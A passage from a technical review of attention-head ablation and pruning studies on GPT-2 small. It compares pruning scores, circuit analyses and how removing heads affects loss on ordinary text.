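| Heads removed | Induction gain destroyed per head | ΔL on the Pile per head (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 12.2 points | 0.018 |
| Other 25 heads | 2.9 points | 0.012 |
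| All 30 | 3.2 points | 0.017 |

These per-head figures are averages over heads removed together, and they depend on the order of removal. Once the other 25 heads are gone, removing the five induction heads adds 0.51 − 0.31 = 0.20 nats, or 0.040 per head, which is over twice what removing them adds in the otherwise intact model. We therefore can't use a single per-head figure for the induction heads to predict the effect of other removals.

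It is also unclear whether 0.09 nats is a large increase in loss for removing five heads in layers 5 to 7, or 0.51 nats for removing 30 heads across the model. As with L4H11 alone, Wang reports the effect of removing the random sets on copying but not on the Pile loss, so we can't tell whether removing these heads raises the loss on ordinary text more than removing random ones.

A similar experiment in the same paper shows why this control matters. Wang ablated the 1,000 MLP neurons whose outputs connect most strongly to the five induction heads. This removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons, and raised the loss on ordinary text from the Pile by 0.11 nats. Ablating random neurons from the same layers raised that loss by 0.05 nats, so random ablation accounts for nearly half of the increase.

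*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* provides the closest available comparison for heads. Pruning a random 20% of heads from GPT-2 small raised its perplexity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.4 to about 38.0. This is a ΔL of about 0.29 nats for removing roughly as many heads as Wang's group contains. It suggests that removing Wang's group may raise the loss more than removing a random set, but the texts are too different to be sure.

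Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to be active together and ablated each group. Xu then compared the effects on loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit with those of ablating matched random sets, a control that Wang's table lacks. The groups passed this test in two standard models of about 1 billion parameters. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, ablating the group lowered the loss. Xu also found that accuracy and the correct token's logit were more reliable measures than average loss, so even a proper control on the Pile might not give a clear answer for GPT-2 small.

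### Induction and function-vector heads

Besides copying repeated text, a model can use context to work out a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. Function-vector heads carry a summary of such a task, and adding their average output to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the examples are uninformative.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, including GPT-2 small. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the head's average output, and measured how much this helped the model recover the correct answer. They did this for 37 tasks, with 100 prompts each.

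The top 2% of heads on this measure rarely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had 5% to 15%. GPT-2 small must be one of the seven, because 2% of its heads is about three, and sharing even one would be an overlap of about a third. However, function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than most other heads, and induction heads usually had higher function-vector scores than most other heads. Removing one type could therefore remove some of the other type's function.

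To separate function-vector heads from induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while leaving the top 2% of the other in place. They mean-ablated 1% to 20% of each model's heads (one to 29 heads in GPT-2 small) and compared the results with removing heads at random.

The results differed between two measures. The first was accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Yin and Steinhardt report that removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads in all 12 models, although they describe the two effects as similar in the smallest, which has 70 million parameters. The gap widened with model size, so it may be modest in GPT-2 small. The paper shows the results for individual models in charts without printed values.

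The other measure was the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts from the Pile. This difference measures how much the extra context helps. In models below 160 million parameters, which include GPT-2 small, removing either type of head had no significant effect on it compared with removing random heads.

This is consistent with Wang's finding that removing five induction heads raises the Pile loss by 0.09 nats. An ablation that raised the loss by 0.09 at both the 50th and the 500th token would leave the difference between the two losses unchanged. Yin and Steinhardt also protected the strongest function-vector heads, so they may not have removed the same induction heads as Wang.

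The null result counts against the idea that GPT-2 small's use of long context depends mainly on its induction heads. Exact copying from a repeated block depends heavily on them, but in ordinary text a model can also use context in other ways, such as picking up its topic and style. A direct test would measure ΔL at late positions, with random heads from the same layers as a control. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) measured late-token loss after removing induction heads, but in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Loss increased more in models that had reused layers during training or while running than in a standard model, so the effect of removing induction heads can depend on how a model acquired its layers, even among models of similar size.

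## Pruning heads and the scores that choose them

Ablation studies usually remove heads to find out what they do. The aim of pruning is to remove a target share of the heads, such as 30%, with as little harm to the model's performance as possible. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹ possible sets of 14 heads (a tenth of the total), too many to test, so researchers give each head a score that estimates its importance and remove the heads with the lowest scores.

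### The procedure

1. Measure the intact model's loss on a test text.
2. Score all 144 heads, using either the weights alone or a separate sample of text.
3. Remove the head or batch of heads with the lowest scores.
4. Measure the loss again on the same test text. The increase is ΔL for that number of heads.
5. Return to step 3 and continue down the original list, or return to step 2 and score the remaining heads again.

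Plotting ΔL against the number of heads removed gives a pruning curve.

Continuing down the original list takes little compute, but it assumes that removing one head doesn't change the value of the others. This can fail badly, because the damage from removing several heads isn't the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If either of two heads can do a job, both may have low scores, and pruning from a fixed list removes both. Re-scoring after the first removal would show that the other head had become important.

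The most direct way to score a head is to measure the loss without it. If the remaining heads were re-scored after each removal, removing half of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 144 + 143 + … + 73 = 7,812 measurements. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) describes a method for larger models that re-scores less often. It measures perplexity without each head, removes as many heads as one layer originally had, and repeats. In GPT-2 small, that would mean removing 12 heads per round, and removing 72 would take 684 measurements.

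### Deleting a head and keeping its average

At each position i, an attention layer adds the outputs of its heads and a bias vector b to the residual stream. Mean ablation of head k replaces its output with a constant μₖ, so the layer adds

Σ Wₕrₕ(i) + μₖ + b = Σ Wₕrₕ(i) + b′, where b′ = b + μₖ

and both sums run over the other eleven heads. The right-hand side contains nothing from head k except its constant. We can therefore delete the head's weights, store b′ in place of b, and have exactly the mean-ablated model. For several heads in a layer, we add all their averages to the bias.

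Ordinary pruning leaves b unchanged, which makes it a zero ablation. Both versions remove the same weights and run at the same speed. The bias can also store any other constant, including the one that Li and Janson's optimal ablation finds. It can't store a separate average for each position, because the layer adds the same bias vector at every position.

Pruning heads in early layers can change the average outputs of later heads. Recomputing a head's average just before deleting it is therefore safer than taking all the averages from the intact model.

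Keeping a head's average output should help most when that output is large but hardly varies. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied heads that direct most of their attention to a special token at the start of the text. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, removing one of these heads had little effect on accuracy in a multiple-choice test. Sok and colleagues suggest that such heads add nearly the same vector whatever the text. If so, the bias could preserve most of what they add, though the experiments zeroed the heads instead of keeping their average.

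Removing half of GPT-2 small's heads cuts only about 11% of its parameters. The gain in speed depends on whether the software removes the weights or just sets them to zero. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleting half of BERT's heads raised its speed by 17.5% when it processed 16 or more examples at once, but by only 1.9% for single examples. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) set the weights of half the heads to zero. The change in speed ranged from a slight slowdown to a gain of about 3.5%, because the software still did the multiplications.

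### Gradient scores

The score in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* estimates the effect of removing a head without removing it. Suppose we multiply the output of head h by a number ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal. The slope of the loss at ξ = 1 gives a straight-line estimate of what happens at 0:

ΔL ≈ −∂L/∂ξ

The score is the average size of this slope over a sample of texts x:

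I = E | ∂L(x)/∂ξ | = E | h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂h(x) |

In the second form, h(x) is the head's output, and the dot product measures how much that output currently affects the loss. One run of the model and one backward pass to compute gradients give this number for every head. Measuring each head's effect directly would take 144 runs.

Because it uses an absolute value, the score estimates the size of a head's effect on the loss for a typical text, whether helpful or harmful, rather than the average ΔL. A head like L10H7, whose helpful and harmful effects largely cancel, could therefore score higher than its ΔL suggests. In a language model, effects on different tokens of the same text can also cancel before the absolute value is taken, so the score depends on whether x is one token, one text or a whole batch.

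Estimating the effect of removing a head from the slope of the loss can be inaccurate because the loss is curved. In the earlier example, two heads each add 2 logits to a correct token's lead of 4. Removing one raises the loss by 0.109 nats, but the estimate from the slope is only 0.036. Once that head is gone, the estimate for the other is 0.238, over six times as high, and removing it raises the loss by 0.566 nats. Re-scoring after the first removal would reveal much of this increase, though the new estimate would still be less than half the actual rise in loss.

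The experiments also rescaled the scores so that their squares added up to one in each layer. This prevents one layer from dominating the ranking, but it discards information about which layers matter more. If one head in a layer has a very large slope, the rescaling pushes the scores of the other heads in that layer towards zero and makes those heads look easier to remove.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* tested the method on two models by removing heads in steps of 10%, without retraining. The translation model lost 20% of its heads and BERT lost 40% before performance fell noticeably, and further pruning caused a sharp drop. BERT has 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2 small, so 40% is about 58 heads. This figure doesn't carry over to GPT-2 small because the experiment measured how often BERT, after extra training for the task, correctly judged whether one sentence followed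 from another. Accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities behind the answers get worse, but next-token loss changes whenever the probability of the correct token does.

Pruning heads in order of their measured single-head effects gave worse results than pruning them in order of gradient score. Direct measurements of single heads are therefore not necessarily a better guide to pruning many heads, because they don't measure how the removals interact.

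### Weight norms

A score based on weights needs no text at all. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, gave each head in GPT-2 small the score

s = √(Σ w²)

where the sum runs over the head's query weights, and removed the heads with the lowest scores.

A small query norm tends to make a head's attention more even, but the score doesn't measure what the head copies or how strongly it writes to the residual stream. Attention depends on the dot product of queries and keys, so doubling a head's query weights and biases while halving its key weights and biases would double its score but leave its output exactly the same. Whether a low query norm predicts a low ΔL in a trained model therefore has to be tested by experiment.

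Dewage and colleagues use all four of a head's matrices and count only unusually large weights. For the query, key and value matrices, they calculate the norm r of each row and give it the value

max(0, r − (m + zσ))

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the row norms in the layer, and z is usually 2. They do the same with the columns of the output matrix and add everything up for each head. One weakness is that every head without an unusually large row or column gets a score of zero, so the method cannot rank those heads against each other.

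They compared this score with four others on five models, not including GPT-2, without retraining and with a single random seed. The best score depended on the model. In RoBERTa-base, which has 144 heads, the gradient score did best at every pruning level and gave a perplexity of 64.7 with half the heads removed. In RoBERTa-large, also with half the heads removed, the gradient score gave a perplexity of 13,485 and the weight-based score gave 45.8. In Mistral-7B, gradient-based pruning gave a perplexity of 93.6 with 12.5% of heads removed and 13.3 with 25% removed. Unless the table contains an error, removing more heads reversed most of the increase in perplexity, which one would not predict from scoring each head separately.

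### Shapley-style scores

A Shapley score comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. For pruning, imagine removing all 144 heads one by one in a random order and noting how much each removal raises the loss. A head's Shapley score is its average increase over all possible orders. Written in terms of the heads still in place,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (143 − |S|)! / 144! ] · [ L(S) − L(S and i) ]

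where S runs over every set of the other 143 heads, |S| is the number of heads in the set, and L(S) is the loss with only those heads present. The 144 scores add up to the cost of removing every head, which single-head increases generally don't.

The exact calculation would need about 10⁴³ sets of heads, so researchers sample orderings of the heads or ignore interactions among larger groups. Averaging also hides differences that matter for pruning. In each of the earlier OR, AND and ADDER examples, removing both heads raises the loss by 0.10 nats and each head gets a Shapley score of 0.05. But we can remove one head without raising the loss only in the OR case, where either head can do the job.

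Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, used a simplified score on GPT-2 small that does not involve the loss. For each of 500 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset, Bouchaffra recorded which position each head attended to most at each point in the text. The score is

φ(i) = H(i) + ½ Σ I(i; j)

where H(i) is the entropy of head i's records, a measure of how much they vary between problems, and I(i; j) is the information they share with those of head j in the same layer.

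The plus sign on the shared information is a problem because a head that duplicates its neighbours scores higher than one that is independent of them, although the duplicate should be easier to remove. Bouchaffra's general formula for interactions, applied to a pair of heads, gives the shared information a minus sign.

The sample is also too small for this kind of record. With 500 problems, the entropy can't exceed ln 500 = 6.215 nats, and it reaches that value when every problem produces a different record. The shared information between heads is almost uniformly 6.215 in BERT's first layer and ranges from about 5.4 to 6.2 in GPT-2 small's. Two unrelated heads would also give 6.215 if neither ever repeated a record, so the BERT values alone can't establish the high redundancy that Bouchaffra infers from them.

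The pruning results are nevertheless better than random at the highest rate. Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring heads in each layer and measured perplexity on GSM8K:

| Nominal share removed | Heads per layer | Perplexity | ΔL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 30.1 | 0.06 |
| 10% | Usually 2 | 31.6 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 2 or 3 | 33.4 | 0.16 |
| 20%, chosen at random | About the same | About 38.0 | 0.29 |

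The percentages are only nominal, since one head per layer is 12 heads, or 8.3% of the model's total, and two per layer is 16.7%. When Bouchaffra removed 12% or fewer, choosing heads at random sometimes gave a lower perplexity than choosing them by score. The score's advantage at 20% could come from finding unimportant heads or merely from avoiding a few very important ones that a random choice may remove. The loss also increased from the first step, so the curve has no range in which removing heads leaves the loss unharmed.

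### Removing 10% of the heads

*Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of scores on GPT-2 small. It reports how much perplexity changes on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, after 10% of the heads (about 14) are removed. The last column converts these changes to nats.

| How the heads were chosen | Change in perplexity | ΔL (nats) |
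|---|---|---|
| Bandit, upper confidence bound | +1.3% | 0.013 |
| Bandit, Thompson sampling | +2.1% | 0.021 |
| Greedy search with a limited budget | +4.7% | 0.046 |
| Taylor (gradient) | +13.4% | 0.13 |
| Fisher (gradient) | +14.5% | 0.14 |
| Wanda-style (weights and inputs) | +33.9% | 0.29 |
| Random | +158.9% | 0.95 |
| Magnitude (weights) | +862.0% | 2.26 |

Bandit algorithms allocate a limited number of noisy trials mainly to the options that have done well so far. The figures for the bandit methods, greedy search and random choice are averages over five seeds. The other four are single results from a fixed set-up, so the small gap between Taylor and Fisher is little evidence that either is better.

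Removing the same number of heads can barely affect the model or make it close to useless, depending on which heads are removed. The damage from random removal had a standard deviation of 203 percentage points, larger than its average, so some random sets must have done far more damage than others. A few critical heads would produce this pattern. Removing L0H10, for example, raised the loss by 1.25 nats on the Andersen story. That head would be in about one random set in ten, and the chance that at least one of five sets includes it is 40%.

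Pruning by magnitude doesn't do poorly in every model of this size. In OPT-125M, which also has 144 heads, removing heads by magnitude raised perplexity by 7.5%, while removing them at random raised it by 21.4%. Heads with low weights seem to be dispensable in one model but essential in another.

### Removing 30% to 70% of the heads

Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned GPT-2 small much further. They zeroed the query, key, value and output weights of each chosen head, did not retrain the model, and measured perplexity on 1,000 sequences from TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.54.

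| Heads removed | Perplexity, lowest query norm | ΔL (nats) | Perplexity, random | ΔL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.37 | 0.71 | 140.10 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 41.24 | 1.27 | 140.65 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 83.79 | 1.98 | 538.39 | 3.84 |

At every pruning level, choosing heads by query norm was far better than choosing them at random. Removing 30% of the heads still doubled the perplexity, which is a large loss for shrinking the model by less than 7%.

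The comparison is confounded because the two methods also distribute their removals differently across layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked query norms across the whole model, but removed random heads at a fixed rate in every layer. The heads with low norms tended to be in late layers. Random pruning always removed heads from layer 0, which contains L0H10 and where a removal changes the input to everything that follows. Part of the advantage of pruning by query norm may therefore come from leaving the early layers alone rather than from identifying unimportant heads within a layer.

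A test of the pruned models' intermediate predictions gives some support for this. Faumi and Sumanathilaka read off a next-token prediction after each layer and looked for the first layer where accuracy fell clearly below the intact model's. With 30% or 50% of heads removed by norm, this happened only at layer 9, later than in any of the other pruned models. A control that removes the same number of heads from each layer as norm pruning does, but picks them at random, could separate the two explanations.

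Each random-pruning result also comes from a single draw. Pruning 50% of heads instead of 30% barely changed the perplexity, which suggests that the particular heads removed mattered more than their number. A different seed might have produced a much lower or higher curve.

Removing the 30% of heads with the lowest query norm only doubled perplexity, which seems to conflict with the previous table, where removing the 10% with the lowest magnitude multiplied it by 9.6. The texts differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. "Magnitude" can refer to different weights, and a score that includes the value or output weights may select quite different heads from one based on queries alone. At least one critical head may therefore have had low magnitude in one study and a high query norm in the other.

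### Masking from both ends of the ranking

In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) damaged GPT-2 models to imitate the language of people with dementia. Their transcripts came from a standard clinical task in which people describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. They fine-tuned each model on some of these transcripts and ranked its heads by their gradients. They then masked growing shares of the heads in the original model, half from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom. They measured the damage using descriptions by healthy participants in a separate study.

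In GPT-2 small, the logarithm of perplexity rose almost linearly as more heads were masked (r² = 0.99). In GPT-2 large and XL, it stayed relatively flat until 40% to 50% of the heads were masked, then rose at an increasing rate. The difference between the small and XL curves was statistically significant. The curves have no printed values, so we can't read off the loss for a given number of masked heads.

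This is good evidence that larger GPT-2 models tolerate more damage of this kind. It doesn't show how many heads we could prune from GPT-2 small, because every step removed some of the heads ranked most important. If pruning started with the least important heads, the curve might be flat at first.

The published ranking runs from 0 to 143, and L0H10 has rank 0. It was therefore among the first heads masked, whether rank 0 marks the most or the least important head. Every damaged version of GPT-2 small lacked L0H10, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model performs when it loses other heads but keeps L0H10.

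Li and colleagues also report that masking 12 heads of GPT-2 small was enough to distinguish, with 83% accuracy, transcripts of people with dementia from those of healthy people. For GPT-2 XL, the best result required masking 1,080 of its 1,200 heads. These counts measure how much damage made a model useful for the comparison, not how many heads it could lose safely.

### Learned gates in GPT-2 XL

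The strongest evidence that the choice of heads matters comes from a larger model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, pruned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. Instead of scoring heads separately, they learned which ones to keep together. Each head had a gate that was either open or closed:

gate = 1 if σ(α) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where σ is a function that turns any number α into a value between 0 and 1. The weights stayed fixed and only the 1,200 values of α changed. All gates started open, and training minimized

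max(0, L(gated) − L(intact)) + λ Σ σ(α)

The left-hand term penalizes any loss above the intact model's, and the sum penalizes open gates. All the gates operate at the same time, so the method accounts for interactions between heads. If the gate on one of two interchangeable heads closes, the left-hand term penalizes closing the other.

After 1,000 training steps on WikiText-103, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected a configuration that closed the gates on 729 heads, or 61% of the total. On a separate part of the dataset, perplexity fell from 10.08 to 9.16, a ΔL of −0.10 nats. Removing 729 heads at random instead raised perplexity to an average of 146.82 over five runs, a ΔL of about 2.7 nats.

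The 729 heads may still do something useful despite the improvement, because choosing 1,200 on/off settings to suit WikiText is a mild form of training on WikiText and can adapt the model to that kind of text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, they closed a different set of 558 heads, and perplexity on LAMBADA fell slightly, from 25.97 to 25.09. They report the loss for each pruned model only on the dataset used to choose its heads, so a head that is useless for WikiText may still be needed elsewhere.

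The same pruning greatly reduced the model's ability to recite its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of memorized passages, the intact model reproduced the next 32 exactly in 5,540 cases, compared with 473 after pruning for WikiText. Average loss on Wikipedia articles did not reflect this change.

### Do the studies agree on which heads can go?

The published lists for GPT-2 small disagree where they can be compared. Bouchaffra's main examples of heads to prune are L0H1 and L1H3. In the ranking by Li and colleagues, L0H10 is at position 0 and L0H1 at position 5, but the table doesn't state whether low numbers mark important or unimportant heads. If they mark important heads, L0H1 is the sixth most important of the 144, which contradicts Bouchaffra. If they mark unimportant heads, L0H10 is the most dispensable, which is hard to reconcile with the increase of 1.25 nats when Ryu removed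 it. L1H3 is at position 71, in the middle of the ranking, so it isn't an obvious candidate for pruning either way.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Bouchaffra removed at least one head from every layer, including layer 0, while query norms mostly select heads in late layers. Two scores could rank the heads within each layer in the same order and still select different sets of heads.

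The test also affects which heads look dispensable. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of heads by query norm, perplexity doubled. Accuracy on the naming task fell from 94.8% to 51.4%, about the same as guessing between the two names, but accuracy on a task that required a later year to complete a date range fell only from 94.0% to 66.1%. Sok and colleagues found that perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy can rank pruning methods in opposite orders. In Llama-3.1-8B with 25% pruned, their method had worse perplexity than a Wanda-based method (20.55 compared with 10.75) but higher average accuracy on multiple-choice tests (63.1% compared with 57.2%).

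The effects of removing a head also appear somewhat consistent across texts. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* compared the effects of removing single heads on two datasets and found a correlation above 0.5 in both models. The heads with the largest effects tended to be the same on both datasets, so critical heads may be easier to identify consistently than dispensable ones. A useful pruning method for GPT-2 small would first have to protect heads like L0H10, then choose among the many heads whose effects are small and vary with the text.

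**Retraining.** Faumi and Sumanathilaka, Li and colleagues, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro left the remaining weights unchanged after pruning. Retraining could lower the loss at a given pruning level, possibly by a lot, by letting the remaining heads and MLPs adjust to the missing heads. Their curves show how much pruning damages the existing model, but they don't show how small a retrained version could be.

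None of the GPT-2 small experiments compares ordinary pruning with pruning that adds each head's average output to the bias. When Li and Janson tested components one at a time on the naming task, mean ablation did less damage than zeroing, and their best constant did much less than either. A substantial part of the 0.71 nats at 30% could therefore come from deleting constants that the biases could have kept. Repeating the same removals with corrected biases would measure that part directly.

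### Is there a definite number of removable heads?

No published experiment supports a figure for how many heads can be removed from GPT-2 small. Such a figure would have meaning only with a stated limit on the damage. For example, it could be the largest number of heads that someone can remove while keeping the increase in loss, ΔL, below 0.01 nats on a given text, with a given removal method and amount of retraining. A poor choice of heads can only underestimate this number, because removing a different set of the same size might do less damage.

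The bandit result comes closest to showing how many heads can be removed. Removing certain sets of about 14 heads raises the loss on WikiText-2 by around 0.013 nats, so at least that many can be removed if that increase is acceptable on that text. The result doesn't set an upper limit. The best published result with 43 heads removed has a ΔL of 0.71, but it relies on query norm, which is a crude score, and uses a different text.

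Gates like those used on GPT-2 XL could give a stronger lower bound at higher pruning rates. The XL result doesn't justify expecting that 61% of GPT-2 small's heads can be removed, because the small model has fewer than an eighth as many heads and seems less redundant. A useful experiment would be to train gates on broad text such as OpenWebText, fold the removed heads' average outputs into the biases, and report ΔL on several other datasets at each pruning level.

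## Whether heads with known functions matter most for loss

Pruning scores rank heads regardless of what they do. To name heads, researchers choose a behaviour, find the heads it depends on, and label each head by its part in that behaviour. If these were the heads whose removal raises the loss most, the labels would also be a guide to importance.

### How a head gets its name

Wang and colleagues worked out their account of indirect object identification from the output backwards. They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, and paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names. Their main tool, path patching, measures how much one head affects a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head or the final residual stream:

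1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run it again on the original sentence. Give the head under study its output from the other sentence, hold all other heads at their saved outputs, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver, and measure the logit difference between the two names.

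Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, which were the three name-movers and the two negative heads. They then looked for heads that affect the name-movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. The values of the S-inhibition heads depended on L0H1, L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9, and the keys of the induction heads depended on L2H2 and L4H11. They found the backup heads only after removing the name-movers.

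Wang and colleagues then tested each label separately. For the name-movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative heads passed the same test with the sign of their output reversed, in 98% of cases compared with 12% for an average head.

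For the S-inhibition heads, they substituted outputs from sentences with different names or a different name order. The logit difference roughly followed

2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the heads carry the correct position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the wrong one. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. These heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name was, and only secondarily which name it was.

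Most of this evidence comes from the task's own prompts, and small changes to those prompts can make the model behave in ways the account doesn't describe. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases instead of 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which they could not do on the original prompts because that name appeared only once.

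### Knocking out the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads were enough by mean-ablating all the others, as well as the 26 themselves at every position where they have no role in the proposed circuit. The averages came from sentences with unrelated names in the same template, so they preserved information about grammar. The isolated circuit kept 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

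They then removed heads from this isolated circuit:

| Removed from the isolated circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 |
| 2 negative heads | 4.07 |
| 3 name-movers | 2.11 |
| 2 previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| 4 induction heads | 0.97 |
| 3 name-movers and 6 of the 8 backup heads | 0.81 |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

The starting value of 2.62 is lower than the expected 3.10 (87% of 3.56), so these figures are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute scores.

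The name-movers produce the answer, but removing them does less damage than removing any other group of helpful heads. The third name-mover, L9H6, even seems to do harm, since removing it after L9H9 and L10H0 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, presumably because backup heads respond. The circuit has no such backups for the S-inhibition heads, and removing those heads almost eliminates the preference for the right name.

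Each of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of its original value in at least one such test. For L9H0 and L11H9, the change was tiny, from 0.45 to 0.41 with the name-movers and negative heads already removed.

The list is not complete even for this task. If it were, removing the same heads from the isolated circuit and from the full model would leave similar scores. The scores were close for random subsets and whole groups, but a worst-case search found mixed sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Heads outside the list must account for that gap.

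### The same head on three similar tasks

In *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*, Lan and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues a sequence. In a typical prompt, one person was born in February, a second in March and a third in April, and the model has to supply the next month for a fourth. Two other versions use numerals and number words in the same templates. The score is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the last member shown, or of the first member for months.

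Each head was removed by replacing its output with the one it produces on a prompt that has randomly chosen members in place of the sequence. The table gives the change in score when each head is removed from the intact model. The figures in brackets are for removal from a small circuit that does the task at about 80% of full performance.

| Head | Suggested role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
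|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | −4.6% (−44.3%) | −91.9% (−78.7%) | −29.9% (−52.1%) |
| L1H5 | Detects similar members | −14.3% (−27.8%) | −38.0% (−18.7%) | −13.2% (not in circuit) |
| L4H4 | Detects members in order | −13.1% (−33.2%) | −52.1% (−34.1%) | −54.4% (−73.2%) |
| L7H11 | Passes on sequence information | −47.2% (−41.6%) | −61.5% (−44.8%) | −46.6% (−45.4%) |
| L9H1 | Successor: promotes the next member | −8.8% (−34.9%) | −29.9% (−27.7%) | −44.0% (−43.0%) |

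Removing L0H1 from the intact model reduces performance 20 times as much on number words as on numerals. Of the five heads, it is the most important for number words and the least important for numerals, although a person would describe both tasks as counting.

Lan and Barez suggest that the model has backup routes for numerals. The figures in brackets support this, because L0H1 matters far more for numerals once most other heads are gone. They regard L0H1 as a general detector of repetition, which is useful here because the prompts repeat words such as "born in". But all three tasks use the same templates, so the repeated words alone can't explain why the model relies so heavily on L0H1 for number words.

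These percentages measure a gap between two logits. A fall of 91.9% means the correct number word barely outranks the previous one, but it doesn't give the change in loss, even on these prompts.

### From a task to average loss

To affect average loss, a head has to matter on enough tokens. If a share f of tokens depends on the head's known function, and removing the head changes the loss by δ on those tokens and δ′ on the rest, then

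ΔL = f δ + (1 − f) δ′

When the head has no effect on the other tokens, only the f δ term remains, as in the earlier example of 1 nat on one token in a hundred.

Suppose that one token in 1,000 (an invented figure) requires choosing between two names, as in the naming task. Removing the name-movers from the full model lowers the logit difference by 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. If we consider only the two names, the loss on such a token rises from 0.028 to 0.033 nats. This adds 0.000005 nats to the average loss over all tokens.

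Destroying the preference completely would raise the loss on those tokens by 0.665 nats, to 0.693. The average loss would rise by only 0.0007 nats, too little to detect with most of the published samples. A circuit can therefore be essential to its task even if removing it produces a ΔL close to zero.

Removing the named heads may raise the loss by much more than this, because they can also affect predictions outside sentences about two people and a gift. On repeated random tokens, Wang and colleagues found that most of the name-movers and backup heads raise the logit of the correct next token, while the negative heads lower it. Those effects are part of the δ′ term, which the naming task does not measure.

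For example, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 suppresses copied tokens of all kinds on broad text, so a frequency estimate based on names alone would have missed most of its effect.

### Named heads and their costs

The table below shows task results alongside the loss on ordinary text. Results marked "names" are logit differences in the isolated circuit before and after removing the head, often with related heads already removed. Results marked "sequences" are the range of reductions across the three tasks in the intact model. An empty cell means the published measurements don't include a figure for removing that head alone from every path.

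| Head | Function | Effect on a task | ΔL on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | Sequences: 5% to 92% | |
| L0H10 | Duplicate-token (fuzzy) | Names: 1.66 to 0.60, without L0H1 and L3H0 | +1.25 (Ryu: zeroed, one story of 41 sentences) |
| L1H5 | Similar-token | Sequences: 13% to 38% | |
| L2H2 | Previous-token | Names: 1.75 to 1.31, without L4H11 | |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | Names: 1.05 to 0.60, without L0H1 and L0H10 | |
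| L4H4 | Sequence detection | Sequences: 13% to 54% | |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | Names: 2.28 to 1.31, without L2H2 | +0.03 (Wang: mean-ablated, 8,192 tokens of the Pile) |
| L5H5 | Induction | Names: 2.12 to 0.97, without L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9 | |
| L6H9 | Induction | Names: 1.46 to 0.97, without L5H5, L5H8 and L5H9 | |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | Names: 0.92 to 0.24, without the other three | |
| L7H11 | Passes on sequence information | Sequences: 47% to 62% | |
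| L8H10 | S-inhibition | Names: 1.01 to 0.24, without the other three | |
| L9H1 | Successor | Sequences: 9% to 44% | |
| L9H9 | Name-mover | Names: 2.62 to 2.26 | |
| L10H0 | Name-mover | Names: 2.26 to 1.91, without L9H9 | |
| L10H2 | Backup | Names: 1.65 to 1.49, without the name-movers, L10H6 and L10H10 | |
| L10H7 | Negative | Names: 3.13 to 4.07, without L11H10 | |
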